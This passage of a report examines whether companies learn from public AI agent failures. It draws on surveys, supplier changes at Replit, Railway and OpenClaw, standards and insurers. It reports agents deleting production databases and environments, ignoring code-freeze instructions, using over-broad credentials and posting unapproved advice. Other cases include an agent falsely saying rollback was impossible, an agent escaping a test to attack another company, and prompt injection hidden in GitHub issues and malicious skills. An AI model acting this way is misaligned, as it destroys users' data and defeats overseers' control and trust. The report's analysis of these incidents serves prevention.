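Miner recommends that companies watch for failures others have disguised and pool information with allied firms. Ashraf concludes that regulators can reduce risk across the market by making it easier to disclose cyber incidents. Both remedies would help most with failures at large companies, since founders like Crane already publish their own.

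### Conditions that favour learning, and how agent failures compare

The research points to seven conditions that make an organisation more likely to learn from another's failure. The table applies them to the agent failures of 2025 and 2026. The last column is inference, since nobody has tested any of these conditions on AI agents.

| Condition | Evidence | Do the agent failures meet it? |
|---|---|---|
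| The organisations are close or alike | Kim and Miner on local banks; KC and colleagues on colleagues and other hospitals | Rarely in size, but often in the products they use |
| The result is very clear | Haunschild and Miner on acquisitions | Yes for deleted databases; no for exposed OpenClaw installations, where victims are hard to identify |
| The failure is serious or gets a lot of attention | Dahlin and colleagues on accidents | Plenty of attention, but most known losses were small or recoverable |
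| Someone explains the causes and the recovery | Kim and Miner on near-failures | Yes for PocketOS; only partly for the gym booking, since the user withdrew his account |
| It differs from earlier failures | Mitsuhashi on nuclear operators | Less and less, as deletions start to sound alike |
| Observers blame something they might do themselves | KC and colleagues' theory, which they did not test | Sometimes; many commenters blamed the victim's competence |
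| Observers have some experience of their own | *An Advantage of Newness* on new banks | Increasingly, as more large companies run agents |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven, so it would be a mistake to count how many a failure meets. Closeness has the most support, from studies in two very different fields. The condition about earlier failures rests on one study of one country's nuclear industry, and the one about blame is mostly theory. No one knows whether strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. The PocketOS failure, for example, got a lot of attention but happened at a company unlike most of those reading about it.

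These conditions suggest that companies will learn specific lessons more easily than general ones. An engineer at a large company that uses Railway could read Crane's post, see how the token and the backups failed, and fix the same problems in their own setup that afternoon. The broader lesson, that an agent may ignore written instructions and use any access it can find, is more valuable because it applies to every supplier. But it only becomes clear when someone compares several failures, and most readers see them one at a time.

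The conditions also suggest that large companies would learn less from another founder's deleted database than they did from PocketOS, even if the loss were greater. They would probably learn far more from a similar deletion at a well-known bank, provided the bank published as full an account as Crane's.

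## Whether large companies have changed what they let agents do

If large companies have learned from the failures involving Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS, they should be giving agents less freedom in their live systems than they would have otherwise. The direct evidence comes from surveys of what companies let agents do, and from failures inside large companies that resemble a startup's earlier public mistake.

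### Three surveys in three months

In the summer of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked technical leaders a question close to this one, which was whether their organisation would let an agent put a code or system change into production after automated tests but no human review. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 66% of 157 organisations either allowed this for low-risk agents or were working towards it within a year. In July the figure was 75% of 108 organisations. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 56% of 140 organisations in August.

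The rise from June to July may not be real, because June's 66% is a share of everyone who answered, while the July and August figures exclude organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents. Another 22% of June's respondents ruled the practice out, and about 12% gave some other answer. If none of that 12% deployed agents, excluding them would raise June's figure to 75% (66 ÷ 88), the same as July's.

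The fall from July to August doesn't have this problem. June and August can also be compared directly if everyone is counted in both months:

| Would agents change production without human review? | June (157) | August (140) |
|---|---|---|
| Already allowed for some low-risk agents | 34% | 27% |
| Working towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Ruled out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |
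| No autonomous agents, or unsure | About 12% | 18% |

Organisations changed their plans more than their practice. The share already allowing unreviewed changes fell by seven points, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The bigger shift was from working towards allowing such changes to ruling them out. Among organisations with agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% in July to 42% in August, which Plumb reports is a statistically significant increase.

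Spending plans hardly changed between July and August. When VentureBeat asked which single investment in reliability would grow most, the share of respondents who chose human review went from 31% to 30%. This is consistent with the other answers, since a company that keeps its current reviewers may not need to spend more on them. But it means the new caution appears mainly in what people said they expected to do.

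### Why the fall may not be a change of mind

Chance would be unlikely to explain a fall from 75% to 56% if the respondents had been random samples of the same companies. Roughly 90 of the organisations surveyed in July and 118 of those surveyed in August had autonomous agents, assuming the share without them was the same in both months. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 points between groups of that size.

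However, the samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not random samples, so the difference between July's 75% and August's 56% could come from who responded. Suppose 90% of enthusiasts and 40% of cautious people favour unreviewed changes. A group with 70% enthusiasts would give 75%, and one with 32% would give 56%, even if no company had changed its policy.

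VentureBeat checked one such difference, the mix of job roles. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July, 88% of those at agent-using organisations said theirs allowed or planned unreviewed changes. This was above average, so having more of these people in August should have raised the overall figure. Instead, the share within this group fell to 61%. The mix of job roles therefore doesn't explain the fall, but the two months' respondents may have differed in other ways.

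August's survey seems to have reached more of OpenAI's customers than July's did, and those customers may also have different views on human approval. The share of surveyed companies using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Plumb treats this as companies adopting the tools, but it would be remarkable for more than a quarter of companies to take up one supplier's product within a month, especially since only 13% had said in June that they were considering it.

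Even a real fall wouldn't show that anyone had learned from a startup's failure. The PocketOS deletion came in April, before all three surveys. VentureBeat rebuilt its questionnaire for June and warns against comparing the results with those from April and May, so there is no comparable measurement from before the deletion. By August, respondents could also have been reacting to the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July, trouble with their own agents, or a new policy from their lawyers.

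VentureBeat also compared companies by size in June. Among those with at least 2,500 employees, 70% allowed or planned unreviewed changes, compared with 64% of smaller ones. VentureBeat concludes that, in this sample, it is wrong to assume large organisations keep human review the longest. But only 57 respondents worked at the larger companies, and the gap would have disappeared if three or four of them had answered differently, so it is safer to say that the survey found no sign of large companies being more careful. A "yes" isn't necessarily careless, since the question concerned low-risk agents. A bank might reasonably let an agent correct spelling on its website without review and still refuse to give it access to customers' accounts.

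### Companies that had already been burned

*Agentic reliability and evaluations*, VentureBeat's July survey, found that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers were the most likely to be removing people from the process. Companies that don't slow down after their own failures seem unlikely to do so because of failures at hobbyists and startups.

Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by a customer-experience consultancy, reports that 49% of the 108 organisations surveyed, or about 53, had such a failure. Renascence blames automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgment too much, and thinks that having a testing process makes companies confident whether or not the process works.

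This explanation doesn't fit these companies very well. The share of all respondents who fully trusted automated tests rose from 5% in June to 13% in July, but VentureBeat attributes the rise mainly to companies that hadn't had a failure. Those that had were much less trusting. The percentages represent about eight people in June and about 14 in July.

A simpler explanation is that companies that use agents heavily have more failures and are also more eager to automate. Suppose 50 companies eager to remove human review run ten agents each, 50 cautious companies run one each, and every agent has a 10% chance of failing a customer during the year. About 33 of the eager companies would have at least one failure, compared with about five of the cautious ones. Nearly nine in ten companies with a failure would be eager to remove human review, even though the failure didn't make any of them eager.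 VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies before and after a failure to find out whether it changes their minds.

A company may also have sensible reasons to automate after a failure. If a tired reviewer approved the change that went wrong, the company might replace the reviewer with a better test. VentureBeat's question doesn't distinguish this company from one that removed the reviewer to save money.

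VentureBeat's figure for such failures rose from 50% in June to 61% in August, partly because of another change of denominator. The August figure leaves out organisations that don't test agents before release. Leaving them out of the June figure too raises it to 54%, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### What the other surveys measured

Most surveys about agents don't cover permissions. The best early measure of attitudes is a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders worldwide by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services paid for it. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work.

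These leaders answered in the same month that Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, and before OpenClaw or PocketOS made the news. Most were already cautious, so a company that restricts its agents in 2026 may already have been doing so before these failures.

Sinch, which sells customer messaging services, asked 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries whether they had pulled back an AI agent after launching it. According to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

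The figure was even higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature governance. This could mean that these companies detect problems that others miss, or that their governance doesn't prevent much. But the figure includes any company that has ever withdrawn an agent, and companies with more agents are more likely to have done so. If each agent had a 20% chance of being withdrawn, 20% of companies with one agent would have withdrawn at least one, compared with 74% of those with six and 83% of those with eight. If companies with mature governance run more agents, that alone could explain their higher figure.

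A rollback can mean closing a service for good or returning to last week's version for an afternoon, so it doesn't necessarily show that a company is retreating from AI. In the same survey, 98% said they were raising their investment in AI, so most of the companies that rolled back an agent were still planning to spend more.

A survey by EMA, a technology research firm, found that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). That phrase describes what the agent did at PocketOS, but it could equally describe an agent that opened a single file it didn't need. The result suggests that this behaviour is common well beyond startups, but it doesn't show how many of these enterprises then reduced their agents' access.

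Claw Times, an online newsletter, reports that 88% of organisations had an agent security incident in the past year, while 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. The article credits both figures to VentureBeat, which may only have published them. It draws on three surveys, including one of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for controlling agents' connections. If both figures came from the same respondents, at least 70% would have had an incident and still believed their policies worked.

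How companies handle agents' credentials is most relevant here, because a credential with too many permissions caused much of the damage at PocketOS. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that 69% of companies let agents share credentials, and that these companies reported more incidents. Sharing undermines least privilege because a shared key needs the permissions for every agent's job. An agent that only needs to read bookings can also delete them if another agent with the same key needs to. In a VentureBeat survey that Plumb links to, 22 of the 37 companies that enforced permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials.

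| Survey result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 32% of agent users let some low-risk agents change production without review (VentureBeat, August) | Practice, as respondents describe it |
| 42% of agent users expect to keep human approval (VentureBeat, August) | Expectations |
| 69% let agents share credentials (VentureBeat) | Practice, as respondents describe it |
| 74% have withdrawn a customer-facing agent (Sinch) | A past action, usually after the company's own trouble |
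| 98% are raising investment (Sinch) | Spending plans |
| 65% have seen agents act out of scope (EMA) | The company's own experience |
| 6% fully trust agents with core processes (Harvard Business Review Analytic Services) | Opinion |
| 87% think their AI controls need to work better (Pogorelec, on Vanson Bourne's survey) | Opinion |

None of these results concerns another company's failure. A survey could ask, "Did you change any agent's access in the three months after the PocketOS deletion, and if so, why?" Some respondents would credit PocketOS for a change they had already planned, so it would help to ask when the change was made and check the date against company records.

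### Amazon's deleted environment

The best-documented agent failure inside a large company happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times first reported it in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent decided the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was disrupted for 13 hours.

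Amazon responded the next day that the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the event. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

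Amazon's account and the newspaper's are compatible. The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the agent did so as part of the repair it chose. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted it too, but its statement doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to.

The same spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user sets it up differently. But a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening. This is a reason to be careful with the surveys, because a manager at a company like Amazon could truthfully say that its agents ask for approval even though one of its teams had stopped requiring it.

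The employee also said there had been two outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable". The Decoder says the second tool was Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, and the public has no way to check which account is right.

Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, which The Decoder reports had not been compulsory before. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the rule covered access for agents as well as people. Amazon's change is still stronger evidence of learning than anything in the surveys, because the company named a specific control that it adopted after a specific failure. It tightened access even though it blamed user error. However, the failure was Amazon's own, and the company described the change as learning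 from its own operations.

The public learned about this outage only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon reviews such events internally through a process it calls Correction of Error, but The Stack estimates that about one a year leads to a full public account.

### Bad advice at Amazon and Meta

Amazon's online shop had several serious outages in March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story, quotes a briefing note for a meeting of engineers. The note listed AI-assisted changes among the features of a "trend of incidents" and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established".

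The note and Amazon's public account differ considerably. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the recent incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

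The headline about senior engineers is also in dispute, since Amazon denies adding approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. But NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports that the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Amazon's denial could still be accurate, because these rules apply to changes whether or not AI helped make them.

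A rule that requires a second person to review changes suits the problem better than one aimed only at AI. An engineer who acts on bad advice from an AI tool makes the change personally, and may not remember or mention where the idea came from. A second reviewer can catch the mistake even if nobody knows AI was involved.

Meta had a similar failure, which The Information reported in March 2026. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without asking the engineer first. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours some engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

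Least privilege for the agent would have done little to prevent the exposure at Meta, because the agent needed permission only to post a message, and a person with much greater access then did the damage. The usual kind of human approval would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the error before the answer was posted. Companies could have learned little about this risk from the startup failures, in which the agent itself deleted the data or cancelled the booking and the obvious remedy was to restrict the agent.

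### Did the same mistakes return?

A repeat is informative only if the earlier failure was already public and the later company had time to act on it. The order of the failures therefore matters, and so does the date each one became public.

| Failure at a large company | Closest earlier failure at a startup or individual | Was it the same mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025: Kiro deleted a live environment | Replit, July 2025 | Largely; an agent could delete a live system without a second person agreeing |
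| Amazon's shop, March 2026: an engineer followed an AI tool's bad advice | Replit, whose agent wrongly said a rollback wouldn't work | Only loosely; Lemkin ignored the advice |
| Meta, reported March 2026: an agent posted advice without its user's approval | Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Partly; both agents acted before their users had agreed |
| OpenAI, July 2026: an agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face | None of the well-known startup cases | No |

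AWS is the clearest case of a large company repeating an earlier agent failure. It had five months after the Replit story to check which agents could delete live systems, and few companies know more about controlling access to servers. Lemkin's Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, whereas AWS's engineers had let Kiro make changes. But requiring a second person to approve access to production could have prevented either deletion, and AWS made this compulsory only after its own outage.

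The Meta comparison is weaker because Yue's story appeared only weeks before the report about the forum, which left a company of Meta's size almost no time to change its tools. It is also weaker because Yue's agent had lost an instruction to wait, and the public account of the forum incident doesn't establish that the engineer had given one.

The OpenAI case, the latest of the four, has little to do with startups' mistakes, because the model broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing it. Mission Cloud, a cloud consultancy, says OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The stated reason was that an upcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. These were major precautions, but OpenAI was responding to what its own models could do.

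Startups do not always fail before large companies do. When PocketOS's agent deleted the database in April 2026, Kiro's failure at Amazon had been public for two months. Both agents tried to fix a problem by deleting something, and both had more access than the people responsible had realised. Jer Crane could have read about the AWS outage and searched his own files for keys that granted too much access, but Amazon's public statement would have given him little reason to, because it described the cause as user error and included few technical details.

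One repeat is weak evidence of how much a company has learned. Suppose a large company would normally have four outages of this kind a year, and a startup's failure prompts it to fix half of the causes. It would still average two a year, with an 86% chance of at least one. If it had learned nothing, the chance would be 98%. An outsider who hears about one outage can therefore hardly tell whether the company fixed anything. Only someone with access to its internal records could.

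Amazon's experience suggests that even divisions of the same company are slow to learn from each other's failures. AWS had added peer review for production access by February, but the shop adopted its two-review rule only after its own outages in March. The shop may already have had a weaker rule, and the two divisions' failures had different causes. Still, the shop's engineers could have learned far more about the Kiro outage from their colleagues at AWS than they could about a failure outside Amazon.

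## Lessons that arrive through suppliers, standards and insurers

Two divisions of Amazon were slow to learn from each other, so it seems unlikely that thousands of unrelated companies will each learn from PocketOS. But a company may not need to learn from a startup's failure if its supplier does. When the supplier changes its product in response, the change can reach every customer, including those that never heard of the startup or thought its founder was foolish.

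Suppose again that each of the four steps of vicarious learning has a 70% chance of success. Of 100 companies acting separately, about 24 will become safer. A supplier has to get through the same steps, but its odds are better because the failure involved its own product and its customers are watching. If it succeeds, all 100 become safer, as long as the safer setting is the default and they leave it on.

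### Replit's separate databases

SaaStr reports that within 72 hours of the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive announced that apps would get separate development and production databases. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation so it would stop telling users a rollback was impossible. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* attributes the separation to the backlash and says it was still in beta. Three days is very little time to build such a feature, so Replit had probably started earlier and released it sooner because of Lemkin.

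Replit now says that its agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify the original. When a user publishes an app whose development database contains data, Replit creates the production database automatically. But owners of apps on the older database system, which Replit used for new apps until December 2025, have to switch on the separate database when they publish. Replit moves such an app to the new system the next time its owner opens it for editing, so an app that its owner never reopens can stay on the old one.

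The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent renames a table and the user doesn't confirm that it was renamed, Replit deletes the table's data.

Users can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one developer calls it "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Another suggests pointing the published app at the development database, which the agent can edit.

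Restoring data works similarly for small and large customers. Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database by default, and the owner can restore the database to any second in the past seven days. Customers on every plan can save storage costs by shortening this period to six hours or turning the history off. Those on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend the period to 28 days.

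Lemkin's original complaint remains partly unresolved. He had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters during the code freeze, and SaaStr says Replit still had no way to enforce a freeze. A new planning mode lets users discuss an app with the agent without it changing anything, but they have to choose that mode.

### Railway's 48 hours

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production database by running the same command. antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes trying to fix a conflict between two storage volumes and deleting the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

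After the PocketOS deletion, Railway took about a week to give the deletion command the 48-hour delay that its website already had. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, gives an AI agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Few other changes after an early agent failure have such a clearly documented cause.

The earlier customer's loss had revealed the same fault, but Railway apparently did not fix it then. Railway may have taken PocketOS's case more seriously because an agent was involved, or because it was the second case in two weeks. But PocketOS's founder also had an audience of millions. If that was why Railway acted, suppliers are more likely to fix faults that embarrass them in public, and a failure that a customer reports quietly may help nobody else.

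The delay applies to every customer, and they can't switch it off. In August, alfer-svg asked Railway to remove a leftover volume at once, and Railway's support bot answered that nobody could shorten the wait (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). Railway now also delays deleting the backups, according to Abdelwahab.

Railway has changed much less about access tokens. Abdelwahab promised only "another look" at how customers choose between them. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can still do anything its owner can do, and Railway recommends it for personal scripts and local development. Tokens for local development tend to end up on developers' machines, which is where PocketOS's agent found one. Railway still lists no ordinary token limited to changing web domains, though other companies' apps can request narrower permissions when a customer logs in to them through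 Railway.

Railway's *Access groups* describes a feature that lets administrators decide who can reach which projects. It is available to customers who commit to a certain level of spending, and it is off until an administrator enables it. The feature doesn't restrict workspace tokens, so a company could carefully limit each engineer's access and still give an agent a token that can reach every project in the workspace.

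### OpenClaw's new defaults

Until February 2026, an OpenClaw installation with no password or token accepted any connection that seemed to come from its own computer. Version 2026.2.19 creates a token automatically if the owner hasn't set one (OpenClaw, 2026). According to *Security*, the developer gumadeiras's record of the code change, owners can still turn authentication off, but only for connections from the same computer. If they also try to open the installation to a network, OpenClaw won't start.

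Other repairs match the ways people had exposed their installations. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the program now rejects visitors who arrive through a reverse proxy if authentication is off, so strangers are no longer treated as if they were sitting at the machine. The one-letter password may still work, because although OpenClaw rejects blank passwords and examples copied from its documentation, its security check only warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters.

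OpenClaw also began screening add-ons, called skills. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February, six days after Koi found 341 malicious skills. OpenClaw sends every skill on its marketplace to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and repeats the scan daily. It blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious, but only puts a warning on suspicious ones. OpenClaw called the screening "not a silver bullet", because a skill can mislead an agent in plain English without containing any harmful code.

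A test version from the end of March went further by making some installations fail by default if a built-in check found dangerous code or couldn't finish (OpenClaw, 2026). Users can override this with an option whose name includes the words "dangerously force unsafe install".

Carelessly written skills are a separate problem. TechInformed reports that the security firm Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 of them, or about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed credentials. A scanner that looks for malicious intent may pass a skill whose author handled credentials badly.

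These repairs reach fewer people than Railway's did, because OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines and each owner has to install the new version. Companies that banned OpenClaw gain nothing directly from these repairs. OpenClaw also offers a stricter configuration that stops the agent from running commands and limits its access to files, but users have to copy it themselves, so the people who most need it may never see it. Of the 180 security reports that Akhond and colleagues examined on OpenClaw's issue tracker, 43 were still open when collected.

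### Copied flaws and copied fixes

A company that bans OpenClaw may still run software derived from it. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that commercial agents often take ideas from influential open-source projects or are forks of them, which are copies of the code that someone else develops separately.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research show that commercial agents can have the same kinds of weaknesses as open-source ones, though they don't count how many commercial agents have such origins or trace any particular flaw from one product to another. In 2025 they carried out two penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, on commercial agents that had gone through stricter reviews than most open-source software. Both tests found serious holes.

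One of these agents fixed bugs that people reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker could hide instructions in a report so that a person saw only blank space while the agent read the full text. A user might then assign the report to the agent without being able to see the hidden instructions. This undercut the developers' argument that anyone who assigned a report to the agent was consenting to everything it did next.

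Fixes can spread through copied code too, but not automatically. A fork of OpenClaw made on 1 February 2026 would have contained the old authentication rules. The fix released later that month would reach the fork only if the fork's developers copied it. Their customers might not know that the product came from OpenClaw, and so would have no reason to ask about the fix.

### The cloud-storage precedent

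Replit, Railway and OpenClaw acted within weeks, but suppliers can take much longer to change a default. Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets were private by default, but customers could make them public, and many did by mistake. In 2013, the security firm Rapid7 found that anyone could list the contents of almost 2,000 of the roughly 12,000 buckets it checked. Professional firms made the same mistake. In 2017, contractors for Verizon and the Republican Party left millions of customers' records and nearly 200 million voters' records in public buckets. Amazon emailed customers, added warnings and, in 2018, introduced a setting that blocks all public access. It didn't turn that setting on for every new bucket until April 2023, ten years after Rapid7's findings. Existing buckets kept their old settings, and owners of new ones could still switch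 the protection off.

### Standards and certificates

OWASP's December 2025 list of the ten main risks of agent applications drew on real failures. The project keeps a public record of agent attacks and accidents, including the Replit deletion. The ten risks include abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, compromised add-ons and other components, and rogue agents that depart from their intended purpose.

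The list already covered the kinds of risk behind OpenClaw's malicious skills and the PocketOS deletion. Railway did not change its deletion command until almost five months after the list appeared, so knowing about the risk in general was apparently not enough to prompt the repair.

The OWASP list is voluntary, and OWASP doesn't certify or penalise companies based on whether they follow it. A buyer has to follow it only if somebody with power over the buyer, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires it. Singapore's IMDA cites the list, but in guidance that is also voluntary.

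The best-known international standard for certifying how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023, before any of these failures. Outside auditors check, for instance, whether an organisation assesses AI risks and assigns responsibility for them, but they don't test whether a particular agent can delete a particular database.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched it in 2025. Certification requires an audit and technical tests of the agent. The standard's requirements overlap with OWASP's lists, so lessons from incidents can reach it indirectly. The company also arranges insurance for certified agents. This gives it a reason to keep the standard strict, since bad agents lead to claims, but also a reason to certify many customers.

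Both schemes are voluntary, and the supplier usually holds the certificate. A certificate can help a buyer choose between products, but an agent that passed its tests with access to ten files may behave quite differently at a company that gives it access to ten million.

### What insurers exclude and require

Insurers can influence a company that ignores standards, because they can refuse to pay for its mistakes. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission for their own exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions.

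Insurers worry partly because of real losses, but the best-known ones didn't come from startups' agents. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. Fraudsters used a fake video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Insurers also fear that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, which hasn't happened yet.

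The exclusions in general liability policies would make little difference to a case like PocketOS, because those policies mostly cover injuries and damage to physical property. A company would normally claim for a deleted database under a cyber policy or one that covers professional mistakes.

An insurance exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, but a condition is more useful because it also specifies what to do. Suppose giving every agent its own credentials costs a company £15,000 a year, and its insurer cuts the premium by £20,000 in return. The company saves £5,000, whatever its managers think of PocketOS.

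Cyber insurers already set such conditions for ordinary security, and sometimes enforce them. In 2022, Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The insurer said the company had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The company agreed to the cancellation. If insurers also sought to cancel policies over false answers about whether agents can delete live data without approval, managers would have more reason to check than when they answer a survey.

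Insurers would find it hard to set the right discount for agents, though, because they can't learn from public records how often agents fail or how much each safeguard helps. They may eventually see enough claims to estimate both, but until then their policy conditions are likely to reflect general security advice more than the record of agent failures.

### Access that a default doesn't limit

In July 2026, more than two months after Railway introduced its delay, Railway's own agent destroyed a customer's data. According to *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026), the customer had asked the agent to set up a new program alongside a live application. The agent reportedly created a database for the new program but then connected the program to the live database, overwriting it.

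The 48-hour delay didn't help, because nobody had deleted a volume. Railway's support bot refused to restore the data and said that the agent's actions counted as the customer's own. It recommended turning on backups, then said that they weren't available on the customer's cheaper plan. Abdelwahab had written in April that Railway's agent submits all destructive operations for review before carrying them out. But a reviewer can easily miss a change like this one, which looks like a routine connection setting until the new program starts writing data.

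Suppliers can repair a fault once they know about it, but they can't decide how much access each customer's agent should have. If an agent found PocketOS's token today and deleted the database again, Crane would have two days to get it back, but the agent could still do everything else his account allowed. Similarly, the maker of a payments agent can add a delay before large transfers, but it doesn't know whether a particular bank's agent needs permission to change the account numbers the money goes to.

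## Whether caution reduces harm or only postpones it

A company that starts using agents a year late benefits from its suppliers' safer defaults, but it still has to decide what its agents can access. By then the agents will be more capable, and the company may trust them with more. Whether the delay reduces harm depends on whether the safer defaults offset the risks of greater capability and trust.

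### Deployments, failures and losses

The expected harm from agents in a year is N × h × L, where N is the number of deployments, h is the chance that a deployment has a serious failure during the year, and L is the average loss per failure. If there are 1,000 deployments, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure, and the average failure costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million. The table shows what might happen if everyone waits a year before starting. All the figures are invented.

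| What changes during the delay | Deployments | Chance of failure | Loss per failure | Expected harm in the first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Failure rate halves | 1,000 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million, a year later |
| Loss per failure rises by half | 1,000 | 2% | $1.5 million | $30 million |
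| Both changes | 1,000 | 1% | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Both changes, then a rush to deploy | 1,500 | 1% | $1.5 million | $22.5 million |

A delay reduces harm in the first year of wide use only if the number of deployments, the failure rate and the loss per failure, each divided by its value before the delay, multiply to less than 1. In the last row the product is 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 1.125, so harm is 12.5% higher than without the delay. If the loss per failure rises by half and the number of deployments stays the same, the failure rate has to fall by more than a third for the delay to help. If the rush also raises deployments by half, the failure rate has to fall by more than 55%.

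In the last row, the delay reduces the expected loss per deployment from $20,000 to $15,000, but total harm rises because there are 500 more deployments. Every company could still truthfully say that waiting had made its agents safer. The extra deployments also bring benefits, so more total harm isn't necessarily a worse outcome.

### Do failures become rarer with time?

Newer agents break fewer rules, but they haven't become much more dependable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings. The researchers measured whether an agent got the same result each time, coped with technical faults and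 reworded instructions, and could tell when it was likely to be wrong. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones.

Safety results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and most of the remaining violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, the same idea as h × L. But they give a severe violation only four times the weight of a minor one. In a real company, a deleted database can cost thousands of times as much as a wrong refund, so expected harm may fall much less than the risk they calculate.

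Their test is also too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters. It consisted of 130 runs, with five attempts at each of 26 tasks. An agent that causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of completing all 130 without one. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide this kind of risk.

New models also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5, a model from mid-2026, that the model behaved slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. But Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection. One small decline within a few months doesn't rule out improvement over a year, but a company shouldn't assume that the next model will be safer in every way.

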